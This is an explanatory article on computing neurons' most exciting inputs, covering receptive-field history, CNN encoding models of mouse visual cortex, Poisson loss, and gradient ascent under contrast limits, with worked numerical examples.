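# Most exciting inputs: synthesising a neuron's preferred stimulus, and its relation to feature visualisation

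## What is a neuron's preferred stimulus, and why compute it?

A sensory neuron's preferred stimulus is the stimulus that makes it respond most strongly. For a neuron in the visual system, this is an image. Physiologists have searched for such images since the 1930s, because an image that strongly excites a cell is often the first clue to what the cell contributes to vision. A most exciting input (MEI) is a preferred stimulus that researchers compute by fitting a neural network to predict the neuron's responses, then gradually changing an image's pixels to increase the predicted response. Researchers who study artificial neural networks apply almost the same procedure to the networks themselves and call it feature visualisation. In both fields, a *unit* is what is being studied, either a neuron in a brain or a neuron or channel in an artificial network. A channel is a group of artificial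 neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image.

In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) describe a neuron that preferred a particular pattern of light. They recorded its electrical impulses, or spikes, in a cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. A spot of light one degree wide, about the width of a little finger at arm's length, drew a weak response when shown in the centre of the region they were testing. A spot eight degrees wide drew none. A vertical slit of light, one degree by eight, drew a strong response, but the same slit turned on its side had no effect.

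Saying that a neuron prefers a vertical slit means that the slit made it fire more than any other pattern the experimenters tried. The neuron might fire more for a pattern they did not try, which is the weak point of most of the older work.

The neuron's receptive field explains the result. A receptive field is the part of the visual field, and the pattern in it, that drives a neuron. Light on a vertical strip in the middle excited this cell, and light on either side of the strip inhibited it. A slit of light that fits the strip therefore excites the cell without inhibiting it. A large spot or a horizontal slit lights both kinds of region, and the effects cancel.

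The usual mathematical stand-in for such a field is a Gabor pattern, a patch of parallel stripes that fades at its edges. Six numbers fix one: two for the position of its centre, and one each for its size, its orientation, the spacing of its stripes and its phase, which is where the light and dark stripes fall within the patch. The matching model of the neuron is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model:

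r = g(w · x + b)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, w is a list of weights of the same length (the filter), b is a constant and r is the predicted response. The model multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve g, which typically keeps the prediction from falling below zero. In this kind of model, the filter is the receptive field, with positive weights where light excites the neuron and negative weights where light inhibits it.

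### Spots, bars and luck

Hubel and Wiesel took the concept of a receptive field from H. Keffer Hartline, who in the 1930s lifted small bundles of nerve fibres from a frog's exposed retina and split them until one active fibre remained. In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) described fibres that fired when a small spot or shadow moved slightly within a particular patch of retina about a square millimetre in area. Some fibres fired for as long as the light stayed on, some mainly when it came on and went off, and some only once it had dimmed.

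Mapping with spots shows where light affects a cell. It reveals the preferred pattern only if the effect of a pattern is roughly the sum of the effects of its parts, and many cells in the cortex barely respond to a spot at all. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, described how he and Wiesel discovered this. After a month of fruitless work with spots and rings, they managed to record from one cell for nine hours. They got nowhere for the first three or four, until the cell began to fire furiously as they were pushing a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it did so only when the shadow was within a narrow range of orientations.

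Bars and edges then became standard stimuli, but searching by hand was still slow. The 1959 paper is based on forty-five cells out of several hundred, and each of the forty-five took between two and nine hours to study. When spots failed, Hubel and Wiesel varied the size, shape and orientation of the light until the cell responded clearly, but they could not tell whether a very different pattern would have worked better. They later found cells that a single image describes poorly. A complex cell responds about equally to a line of the right orientation anywhere in its receptive field, whereas a simple cell, which has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, responds much less when the line shifts.

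Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, point out that many V1 neurons belong to neither class and that the classical models often fail to predict responses to natural images. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, argue more generally that hand-picked stimuli may have missed the images that drive visual neurons best.

### Searches that use the responses

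In spike-triggered averaging, also called reverse correlation, the experimenter shows a long stream of random patterns instead of choosing each stimulus, then averages the patterns that came just before a spike. In the average, pixels where light excites the cell are bright, pixels where light inhibits it are dark, and pixels that make no difference are grey. *The RF-cinematogram* describes a version that maps several neurons at once, across space and time, without matching the stimulus to any cell's preferred position or orientation. If the neuron is an LN neuron and the patterns are suitably random, the average is a scaled copy of the filter w.

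For other neurons, averaging the images that precede spikes can produce a blank map. The standard model of a complex cell, the energy model, passes the image through two Gabor filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle, squares both outputs and adds them. Squaring removes the sign, so an image and its photographic negative produce the same response. In a random stream of images, the two appear equally often and precede equally many spikes, so they average to a uniform grey even though the cell fires strongly at the right stripes.

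Online searches avoid the assumption of linearity by adjusting the stimulus while the recording is under way. In 1974 Harth and Tzanakou introduced one called ALOPEX ("Algorithm of Pattern Extraction") and used it on neurons in the frog's visual tectum, a midbrain area. DiMattina and Zhang (2013) explain how it works in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*. The computer alters the current pattern at random, measures how the firing rate changes, and correlates the two. It then shifts the pattern in the direction associated with more firing and repeats the process, so the firing rate tends to rise over many rounds.

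In *Stimulus optimisation in primary visual cortex*, Foldiak (2001) applied the same principle to the individual pixels of an image in monkey V1. The search quickly produced stimuli that agreed with conventional measurements, even for complex cells. When Foldiak repeated the search on one complex cell, the runs ended in patterns with different phases. An energy-model cell should behave this way, because many images excite it equally well and a search stops at the first one it reaches.

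DiMattina and Zhang also explain why such searches disappoint. A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so the direction that increases firing can only be estimated. The search can also stop at a local maximum, and no experiment can prove that there isn't a higher one. Genetic algorithms maintain a population of stimuli, select those that evoke the most firing, and recombine and mutate them. They are less likely to get stuck, but they too need the cell's response to every candidate. Some of the successful searches kept the problem small by using stimuli described by a handful of parameters, such as sounds with four parameters.

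### The arithmetic of a direct search

The experiment that established the MEI illustrates the difficulty. Walker and Sinz (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, showed grey-scale photographs to awake mice and recorded from V1. For modelling, they shrank each photograph to 36 by 64 pixels. Even at that resolution, the possible images form a space of 2,304 dimensions, one per pixel. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power 2,304 possible images, a number with 694 digits.

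By comparison, the team could show 5,000 different photographs in the recording session, plus another 100 that they repeated ten times each to see how reliable the responses were. Each image appeared for half a second, followed by a blank of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the 6,000 presentations took about an hour and a half.

An experimenter could instead spend the same time increasing a neuron's response directly, step by step. Testing one pixel at a time to find which changes raise the response takes 2,304 presentations, or about 35 minutes, for a single step for one neuron, with only one noisy response per pixel. ALOPEX changes all the pixels at once, so it can take a step after far fewer presentations, but each pixel's effect is then mixed up with the effects of the other 2,303. A pattern being optimised for one neuron is also of little use for the neuron next to it.

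Picking the best of a large set of photographs does not solve the problem. Xiao and Kreiman tested this on units of an artificial network, where they could try every photograph in the collection. For the network's goldfish detector, the best of 10,000 randomly drawn photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the best of all 1.4 million, a picture of a goldfish, gave 40.55. An image that a search algorithm built up over 10,000 presentations reached 72.42. Across units, the best response in a random sample grew roughly with the logarithm of the sample's size, so each tenfold increase in photographs added about the same small amount.

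### Fitting a model, then searching the model

Researchers can instead use the recording time to show the neurons a broad set of images. They then fit an encoding model, which predicts neural responses from the stimulus, and search for the best image in the model. The model's predictions are immediate and noise-free, and researchers can generate as many as they need. Because the model is a known mathematical function, a computer can calculate exactly how the prediction would change with each of the 2,304 pixels. One short calculation therefore replaces a 35-minute estimate. The same set of recordings can also be used to model every recorded neuron. Walker and Sinz recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each mouse, so 5,000 photographs gave them more than ten million responses.

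The result then depends on the model. An LN model has 2,304 weights per neuron for images of this size, which 5,000 photographs can barely determine, and it misses any nonlinear features the cell responds to. A model with a separate weight for each pair of pixels would need about 2.7 million weights per neuron, far too many to estimate from 5,000 photographs. Walker and Sinz used a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image. All the recorded neurons share its early layers, so those layers can learn nonlinear features from the pooled data. MEIs are also useful for building a decoder, which reverses an encoding model by reconstructing the stimulus from the neural responses.

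The MEI is then the image, within a fixed limit on contrast, that maximises the encoding model's predicted response for one neuron. In symbols, with f for the model's prediction for that neuron,

x* = argmax f(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ ≤ R

where "argmax" means the x at which f is largest. The pixel values count up and down from mean grey, and ‖x‖, the norm of the image, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The bound R is a norm constraint. It amounts to a cap on RMS contrast, the standard deviation of the pixel values, because for an image whose average is mean grey the RMS contrast is the norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

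Without a limit on contrast, the search for a preferred stimulus would often have no useful answer. Many sensory neurons fire more as contrast rises, so a search could keep raising the predicted response just by making the blacks blacker and the whites whiter. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem about layered networks with increasing gain functions, non-degenerate connections between layers and no growth in the number of neurons from layer to layer. In such a network, the response cannot peak in the interior of the allowed set of stimuli. The best stimulus always lies on the boundary, so the contrast limit helps define it. Two MEIs are comparable only if they share the same limit, which is why Walker and Sinz matched all their images for mean luminance and RMS contrast before showing them to the mice.

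For an LN model with a rising curve g, the MEI can be found without a search. The prediction grows with w · x, and among images of a given norm that product is largest when x is a scaled copy of w. For example, with two pixels, weights of 3 and −4, and a norm of 1, the best image is (0.6, −0.8), which gives w · x = 5. Putting all the contrast into the second pixel gives only 4. The MEI is therefore the same picture as the receptive field. The energy model of a complex cell also has Gabor patterns as its best images. So if these models described V1 neurons correctly, the neurons' MEIs would be the familiar stripes.

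Walker and Sinz computed MEIs for 750 neurons in five mice. The images differed strikingly from Gabor patterns, with sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dotted textures and curved strokes. These shapes excite the fitted network, but they may not excite the real neurons as much. A deep network can go wrong on images unlike those it was trained on, and an MEI is almost by design such an image. Walker and Sinz therefore showed each neuron its own MEI in the same mice over the following days.

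## How is a model of the neuron built?

Walker and Sinz recorded the mice's responses to photographs, fitted their model overnight, and first showed the mice MEIs the next day. The neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium rises in an active cell. A microscope filmed the glow about eight times a second, and software estimated each cell's activity from the film. The model predicts this estimated activity, summed over the half second that starts 50 milliseconds after an image appears, rather than a direct count of spikes.

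### Core, readout and two corrections

Most of the model is its core, a three-layer CNN that all the neurons share. The first layer slides 32 filters of 15 by 15 pixels over the photograph, and the next two each slide 32 filters of 7 by 7 over the previous layer's output. After each layer, a nonlinear function leaves positive values unchanged and flattens negative ones. Without this function, the three layers would be equivalent to a single linear filter. The core stacks the outputs of all three layers, so it describes each image location with 96 numbers, called features.

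The readout turns features into responses. Each neuron has its own location (xᵢ, yᵢ), which stands for the centre of its receptive field, and its own weight for each feature:

oᵢ = g(wᵢ · v(xᵢ, yᵢ) + bᵢ)

Here v(x, y) is the list of features at a location, wᵢ is the neuron's list of weights, bᵢ is a constant, and the curve g keeps the response positive. This is an LN model with features from one location in place of pixels. The actual readout uses the features at several degrees of blur, with separate weights for each, because blurring helps the fitting procedure find the right location. Each neuron still has far fewer numbers to estimate than the 2,304 pixel weights of an LN model.

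Two small networks correct for variables the experimenters could measure but not control. Mice cannot practically be trained to hold their gaze still, so the same photograph lands on different parts of the retina from one showing to the next. The shifter takes the pupil's position, tracked by a camera, and moves all the neurons' locations by the same amount. The modulator takes the pupil's dilation, the rate at which the dilation is changing and the animal's running speed, all of which vary with brain state. It returns a gain for each neuron that multiplies its prediction.

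For comparison, Walker and Sinz also fitted an LN model with the same readout, shifter and modulator. They made it by removing the nonlinear activation functions from the core, so any gap in accuracy between the two models comes from the core's nonlinear features.

### The Poisson loss

Fitting means adjusting all these weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the recordings. Walker and Sinz used the Poisson loss, which for one image is

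L = (1/m) Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ log r̂ᵢ)

where m is the number of neurons, r̂ᵢ is the predicted response of neuron i and rᵢ is the recorded one. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard model of spike counts. If a neuron fires r̂ spikes on average, the probability of counting r spikes is e^(−r̂) r̂^r / r!. The negative logarithm of that probability is r̂ − r log r̂ + log r!, and the last term drops out because it does not depend on the prediction. A small loss therefore means that the recorded responses are probable under the model. For any one response, the loss is lowest when r̂ equals r.

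In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the spike count of a neuron that fires often varies more from trial to trial than that of a neuron that rarely fires. The Poisson loss accounts for this. Suppose the model predicts 9.1 for a response of 10, and 0.1 for a response of 1. Both predictions are 0.9 too low, so a squared-error loss would penalise them equally, but the Poisson loss exceeds its minimum by 0.04 in the first case and by 1.40 in the second. An error of 0.9 is ordinary noise for a neuron that fires ten spikes, but for a neuron that rarely fires it means the model has missed one of the few images that excite it.

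There is good evidence for this choice, but not all studies agree. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger model of mouse visual cortex, for which the Poisson loss performed 9.6% better than squared error. Kindel and colleagues found the opposite in monkey V1, where squared error, scaled by each neuron's variance, did better than a likelihood-based loss. The difference may arise because they fitted responses averaged over 20 showings of each image, and averaging makes noise smaller and closer to the bell-shaped noise that squared error assumes.

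Walker and Sinz used 4,477 of the 5,000 photographs to adjust the model's weights and the other 523 to decide when to stop training. When the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on those 523 had not improved for ten passes through the training data, they went back to the best version, lowered the step size and continued until progress stalled again. They also penalised jagged filters in the first layer, which matters later, when the model's gradients determine how to change an image's pixels.

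### Accuracy and the noise ceiling

Walker and Sinz tested the model on 100 photographs that each mouse saw ten times and that were not used for fitting. A prediction based only on the image cannot capture how responses vary between showings of the same image, which limits its accuracy. To estimate this limit, they used the average of nine responses to an image to predict the tenth, and called the resulting correlation the oracle. Their CNN reached 77.8% of the oracle, pooled over all mice and neurons, and clearly outperformed the LN model. For this comparison they held the pupil and running inputs at their averages, because the oracle has no information about the animal's state and a model that did could score above 100%.

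The 77.8% is a ratio of correlations, not a share of variance. Its square, about 0.61, is a rough estimate of the share of the predictable variation that the model captures. This estimate is slightly too high, because an average of nine noisy responses is still noisy, which makes the ceiling a little too low.

The average also hides large differences between neurons. Kindel and colleagues reached 0.56 of their estimated ceiling across 355 neurons, but 0.69 for neurons that fired more than five spikes a second. They estimated the ceiling from simulated responses with the same mean and spread as the real ones. Walker and Sinz computed MEIs only for neurons that responded reliably and that both the CNN and the LN model predicted well, and they favoured those for which the CNN had the largest advantage. The corners and checkerboards in their MEIs therefore come from cells in which nonlinear features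 mattered most, and are weaker evidence of how common such preferences are in V1.

### What a rarely active neuron gains from the others

A neuron that fires on average one spike for every ten images produces about 450 spikes over 4,477 photographs, far too few to fit even an LN model. In the shared core, every neuron's prediction errors adjust the same filters, so this neuron's own spikes are needed only to determine its location and its mixture of features.

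In *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*, Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017) use a thought experiment to explain the benefit of pooling data across neurons. If ten neurons compute exactly the same function at ten known places in the visual field, an experimenter can shift the images to line them up and pool the data, which is as good as having ten times as many images for one neuron. They tested the idea on simulated neurons with known filters, which responded with realistic noise at a rate equivalent to one spike per second over a tenth of a second. Fitting each neuron separately by linear regression explained about 60% of the explainable variance after 4,000 images. A CNN fitted to ten neurons together reached the same level with less than a quarter of the data. Larger populations helped further, but the gain began to level off between 100 and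 1,000 neurons.

With few images, the remaining difficulty was finding each neuron's location. A network fitted to 1,000 neurons recovered a cleaner filter from 256 images than separate regressions did from 4,096. But it predicted less well, 55% against 65%, because it had estimated the neurons' locations imprecisely.

Sharing a core has limits, because real neurons do not all have the same filter, as the simulated ones did. If a cell responds to something no other recorded cell responds to, the core is unlikely to learn the feature it needs, and the model can only approximate the cell with features that suit the others. The cell's MEI may then look more like the other cells' MEIs than it should. The same fitted models are also used for decoding, where rarely active neurons cause a further problem.

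### How the readout changed

Klindt and colleagues used a factorised readout, in which each neuron has a map of weights over all locations, multiplied by a list of weights over features. The map gives the locations the neuron responds to, and the list gives the features. The map has many entries, so they added a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.

Lurz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in data-driven models of primary visual cortex*, tested whether a core fitted to some animals also describes others. They designed a simpler readout so that the core would have to do all the nonlinear processing. Their Gaussian readout keeps only a pair of coordinates per neuron, as Walker and Sinz had done, but draws them at random from a bell-shaped distribution during fitting. Random draws sample a neighbourhood, whereas a single fixed point gives the fitting procedure information only about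 the points right next to it, so the draws make it easier to move a badly placed neuron to the right spot. After fitting, the model uses the centre of the distribution.

Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, note that the best current models use this readout, but they found that the older factorised readout reproduced the neurons' tuning more consistently when they fitted the same network several times from different random starting weights. The assumption of one fixed location is also weaker beyond V1. According to *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025), a neuron's receptive field does not necessarily stay in one place in V4, a later stage of the monkey's visual cortex. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), models with a shared core and separate readouts predicted 84% of recorded V1 neurons well enough to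 keep for further analysis, but only 52% of V4 neurons.

### Features from image classification

The models so far are data-driven, meaning that the neural recordings determine both the features and the weights. A task-driven model takes its features from a network already trained for another purpose, usually to name the objects in photographs. Researchers run the images through that network up to a chosen layer and, for each neuron, fit only the weights on that layer's features. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) writes the neuron's predicted response as ŷ = a · w, where a is the list of features for an image and w is the neuron's fitted weights.

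The approach works because networks trained to recognise objects develop features that partly resemble those of the primate visual system. It also needs much less neural data, which suits monkey experiments, where recordings often cover tens or hundreds of neurons instead of thousands. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a network model of the primate visual system to make images that drove V4 sites beyond their natural range. However, the model can only describe the neuron as a mixture of features the network already has, so no choice of weights can supply a feature that the neuron uses but object recognition never required.

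In mice, data-driven models have done better than models that use pretrained weights. Deng, Schwendeman and Guan (2024), in *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex*, cite evidence that pretrained weights help little there, and their own data-driven model won the images-only track of SENSORIUM 2022, a competition to predict the responses of mouse V1 neurons. Which approach does better depends on the amount of neural data, because a core can learn its own features from recordings of thousands of neurons but usually not from a few dozen.

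### One core for many mice

Wang and colleagues extended the sharing from the neurons of one mouse to those of many. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that were watching natural videos. They trained a single core on data from eight of these mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas and more than 900 minutes of video. This core has the same role as the core of Walker and Sinz but handles moving images, using filters that extend over time and a recurrent part that carries information from one moment to the next. They call the result a foundation model, the machine-learning term for a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to new uses.

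To model a new mouse, they froze the core and fitted only the readout and the corrections for gaze and behaviour. As a control, they trained complete models from scratch on the new mouse alone. On new natural videos, the control models needed more than 60 minutes of recording to reach a median correlation of 0.65, after dividing by the noise ceiling, in every mouse, while the models with the frozen core needed less than 30.

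The more demanding test used stimuli absent from training: still photographs, drifting Gabor patterns, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of randomly moving dots. For drifting Gabors, the models with the shared core exceeded a median of 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while the control models needed over an hour to do as well. Wang and colleagues also compared about 30,000 neurons with their models. Among the 11% most strongly tuned to orientation, the preferred angle in the model differed from the measured one by a median of 4 degrees. For the 43% that met a looser threshold, the median difference was 7 degrees.

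A model trained only on natural videos can predict responses to patterns that look nothing like them, at least when it has enough data, but that doesn't mean it works like a mouse's visual system. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested the foundation model with gratings and moving patterns and examined its internal units as a physiologist would examine cells. Some units in the early layers responded strongly to everything, which no cells in the retina do, and many of the model's outputs had brief responses that were absent from V1. Bertram and colleagues call the model only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics.

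An MEI depends on the relation between image and response, so a model with the wrong internal parts could still produce the right image. But models with different internal parts can agree on natural images and disagree elsewhere. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight models of mouse V1 on the same videos. Models that predicted neural activity better generally carried more usable information about orientation, contrast and motion. But for two models with almost identical prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, the researchers could read the orientation of gratings from one model's features with 78% accuracy and from the other's with only 61%.

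### Why accurate predictions can come with wrong slopes

The search for an MEI follows the model's gradient, the slope of its prediction with respect to each pixel. Fitting tests the model's predictions only on the kind of image in the training set, and never tests these slopes directly.

A model can predict a neuron's responses perfectly on one set of images and still give the wrong MEI. Suppose a neuron responds to two pixels with x₁ + x₂, so its weights are (1, 1), and the two pixels are equal in every training image. A model with weights (3, −1) then predicts every response perfectly, and so does one with weights (0, 2). Both would also score 100% on test images of the same kind, but their weights differ, and so do their MEIs. Among images with a norm of 1, the neuron's true MEI is (0.71, 0.71), which produces a response of 1.41. The model with weights (3, −1) gives (0.95, −0.32) as the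 MEI and predicts a response of 3.16, but the real neuron would respond with 0.63.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Patterns in which they differ sharply, such as a fine checkerboard, are faint in the training images, so the recordings contain little information about how the neuron responds to them. The search, however, can put all its contrast into such a pattern. It also follows the steepest rise in the predicted response, including where the model overestimates the true response. Penalising large or jagged weights reduces this problem by favouring, among models that fit equally well, one with smaller or smoother weights. In the two-pixel case, the smallest weights that fit the data are the true ones, (1, 1), but the simplest fit is not guaranteed to be correct for a real neuron.

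Task-driven models lose accuracy even on images much closer to the training images than an MEI is. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded responses to 8,233 photographs in seven monkeys, mostly in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object vision. They fitted models on part of the photographs and tested them on the quarter that ranked highest on a property such as contrast or colour saturation. Depending on the network and the property, the models were 20% to 66% as accurate as on ordinary test images, and accuracy tended to be lower when the test images were less like the training images.

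The results of Wang and colleagues are more encouraging, but experimenters chose their Gabors and dots without regard to the model. A model can correctly predict responses to most patterns of a certain kind, and a search can still find the patterns it gets wrong.

Averaging several fitted models removes some of these errors. In the two-pixel case, the average of the models (3, −1) and (0, 2) has weights of (1.5, 0.5) and an MEI of (0.95, 0.32). The real neuron would respond to this MEI with 1.26, compared with 0.63 and 1.00 for the MEIs of the separate models. Walker and Sinz trained four copies of their network from different random starting weights and averaged the four gradients at every step of the search. The copies agree on the slopes that the data determine well. Slopes that depend on the random start differ between copies and partly cancel. If the errors were independent, averaging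 four copies would halve them.

Deng and colleagues also found that averaging five models raised the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by about 5%, and that going from five to ten added less than 1%. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) describes a related method for models of human visual cortex, in which a synthesised image has to satisfy several models at once. Neither method corrects an error that all the models share. Copies with the same architecture, trained on the same 4,477 photographs, can all be wrong in the same direction about a pattern that none of the photographs contained.

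## How does gradient ascent produce a most exciting input?

Fitting an encoding model changes the model's weights while the photographs stay the same. To compute an MEI, a computer keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels of a single image until the predicted response for one neuron stops rising. It does this by gradient ascent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the predicted response with respect to each pixel. Each step adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, which brightens pixels with positive slopes and darkens those with negative slopes, with larger changes to more influential pixels. Of all changes of the same small size, this one raises the prediction most.

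### The algorithm

Most recipes follow the same steps, though some leave out the smoothing or the clipping:

1. Start from a random image, usually white noise, in which each pixel is an independent draw from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Run the image through the fitted model and note the predicted response of the chosen neuron.
3. Compute the gradient of that response with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation does this by working backwards through the network's layers and combining their slopes, at a cost similar to that of the prediction itself.
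4. Multiply the gradient by a step size and add the result to the image.
5. Smooth away fine grain, by filtering either the gradient before the step or the image after it.
6. Renormalise: shift the pixel values so that their average is mean grey again, and scale them so that the image has the allowed norm.
7. Clip any pixel that is now brighter or darker than a set limit.
8. Stop if the prediction has levelled off or the number of rounds has reached its maximum. Otherwise go back to step 2.

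The code library *featurevis*, by ecobost, condenses one round into a formula:

x ← p(x + α · g(∇f(x)))

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the model's prediction, α is the step size, g filters the gradient before the step, and p modifies the image after it. Renormalisation and clipping are part of p. Smoothing can be part of either g or p, with different results.

The procedure works for any model that a computer can differentiate. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) applies it to models of the human brain. The input can also be a video. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a search for the 40-frame clip, with frames of 36 by 64 pixels, that most excites a nerve ending in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals directly from the eye.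 Each clip consists of 92,160 numbers. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it leads to the least exciting image.

The model's other inputs also need values during the search. In the superior colliculus study, the behavioural inputs stayed at intermediate values from the training data. In *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, the researchers set every neuron's readout location to the centre of the image before the search. Because the neurons share a core, moving a neuron's readout location simply moves its MEI, so this step centred all the MEIs and made them easier to compare.

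### Two recipes

Walker and Sinz made their images to show to mice, whereas Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík made theirs for use in a decoder (*MEIcoder*, 2025). Both groups used models fitted to recordings from mouse V1, but they handled contrast and fine detail differently.

| | Walker and Sinz | Sobotka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | White noise | Random image with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15 |
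| Gradient | Average over four networks | From one encoding model |
| Smoothing of the gradient | Filter that weakens high frequencies, with exponent 0.1 | None |
| Smoothing of the image | Blur after every step, with a filter that narrows as the search goes on | None |
| Contrast | Matched to a common value once the search is over | Reset to mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15 after every step |
| Limit on single pixels | None | Values beyond 1 in size cut back to 1 |

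In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the 2019 experiment, still averaged four networks, but they blurred only the gradient and reset the image to mean 0 and an RMS contrast of 0.25 after every step.

Stopping rules also vary. Ding and colleagues ran every search for 1,000 rounds, and the example in the documentation for *mei*, sinzlab's software package for computing MEIs, uses the same number. The retina study ran each search for at least 100 rounds, then stopped it once the prediction had changed by less than 0.001 in each of ten consecutive rounds, or at round 1,000 at the latest. This is a strict test of convergence, since the predictions ranged from about 1 to 10, but a search can also pass it on a nearly flat stretch below the peak. A search with a fixed number of rounds may end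 while the prediction is still rising.

### Why the search needs a fixed norm

Without a limit on contrast, gradient ascent on a neuron that simply adds up weighted pixels never settles on an image. For example, if an image has two pixels and the filter is w = (3, 4), the response is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the gradient is (3, 4) for every image. With a step size of 0.1, each round adds (0.3, 0.4) to the image and 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.5 to the response. Starting from the image (1, 0), the response goes 3, 5.5, 8, 10.5 and so on. The image comes to resemble the filter because the starting values matter less and less, but its contrast keeps growing and soon exceeds what any screen can display.

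If the norm of the image must equal R, the best image for such a neuron is a scaled copy of its filter, and a short argument proves it. Let u = w/‖w‖ be the filter scaled to a norm of 1, and measure the distance between an allowed image x and the scaled filter Ru. A squared distance cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖x − Ru‖² = ‖x‖² − 2R(u · x) + R² = 2R² − 2R(u · x)

where the last step uses ‖x‖ = R. Rearranging gives u · x ≤ R, and multiplying both sides by ‖w‖ gives

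w · x ≤ R‖w‖

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a linear neuron's response w·x to an image x of norm R is at most R‖w‖, and it reaches this maximum only when x = Rw/‖w‖. For w = (3, 4) and R = 1, the best image is (0.6, 0.8) and the response is 5.

Gradient ascent with renormalisation finds this image without using the formula. The table shows the search from the same starting image, (1, 0), with the same step size of 0.1.

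| Round | After the step | After rescaling to norm 1 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1.00, 0.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (1.30, 0.40) | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (1.26, 0.69) | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (1.18, 0.88) | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| 4 | (1.10, 1.00) | (0.74, 0.67) | 4.91 |
| 5 | (1.04, 1.07) | (0.70, 0.72) | 4.96 |

This works because each step changes only the part of the image that points along the filter. That part starts with length 0.6, and each step lengthens it by 0.5. The part at right angles to the filter starts with length 0.8 and does not change during the step. The rescaling then shrinks both parts by the same factor, so the part at right angles gets shorter every round, until almost nothing but the filter is left. In a full-size image, the same thing happens to pixels outside the neuron's receptive field. Their slopes are zero, so no step changes them, and the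 rescaling shrinks their random starting values towards zero.

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) applied this form of the search to units of artificial networks, rescaling the image after every step to the average norm of the training images. Its objective requires the norm to equal the limit, while other researchers describe the limit as a maximum. The retina study, for example, gives a maximum norm of 30, but its formula multiplies the image by 30/‖x‖ in every round, which also enlarges an image whose norm is below 30. The two versions have the same solution if the response keeps rising with contrast. If a neuron responds best at a moderate contrast, they can give different images, and only the version with a maximum allows the lower-contrast image that excites the neuron more.

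### What the numbers mean

Some researchers state the limit as a norm and others as a standard deviation, which must be multiplied by the square root of the number of pixels to give the norm. Sobotka and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.15 over 36 × 64 = 2,304 pixels gives a norm of 0.15 × 48 = 7.2, and Ding and colleagues' 0.25 gives a norm of 12 at the same resolution. The decoding study also used smaller images from two other datasets, for which a standard deviation of 0.15 gives a norm of 4.2 at 22 × 36 pixels and 3.0 at 20 × 20.

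A norm limit therefore means little without the size of the stimulus. The superior colliculus study's limit of 50 is much larger than 7.2, but it is spread over 92,160 values, which gives a standard deviation of 0.16. The retina study's limit of 30 applies to clips of 50 frames with 18 by 16 pixels in two colours, which gives a standard deviation of 0.18. Each study uses its own pixel units, so these similar figures do not show that the contrasts on the screen were equal.

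To choose their contrast limit, Ding and colleagues computed MEIs for thousands of neurons, averaged the regions those images covered, and measured the contrast of the training photographs inside the averaged region. This gave a limit of 0.25. They wanted to keep the synthetic images within the range of contrast on which the model had learned, and to avoid saturation.

A limit on the norm of the whole image does not determine the contrast in the part that excites the neuron. Gradient ascent puts contrast where changing the pixels changes the response, which is usually a small patch. If all of a norm of 7.2 goes into a patch of 12 by 12 pixels, the standard deviation within the patch is 7.2/12 = 0.6, four times that of the whole image. A neuron with a small receptive field therefore gets a small, intense MEI, and a neuron with a large one gets a larger, fainter MEI with the same norm.

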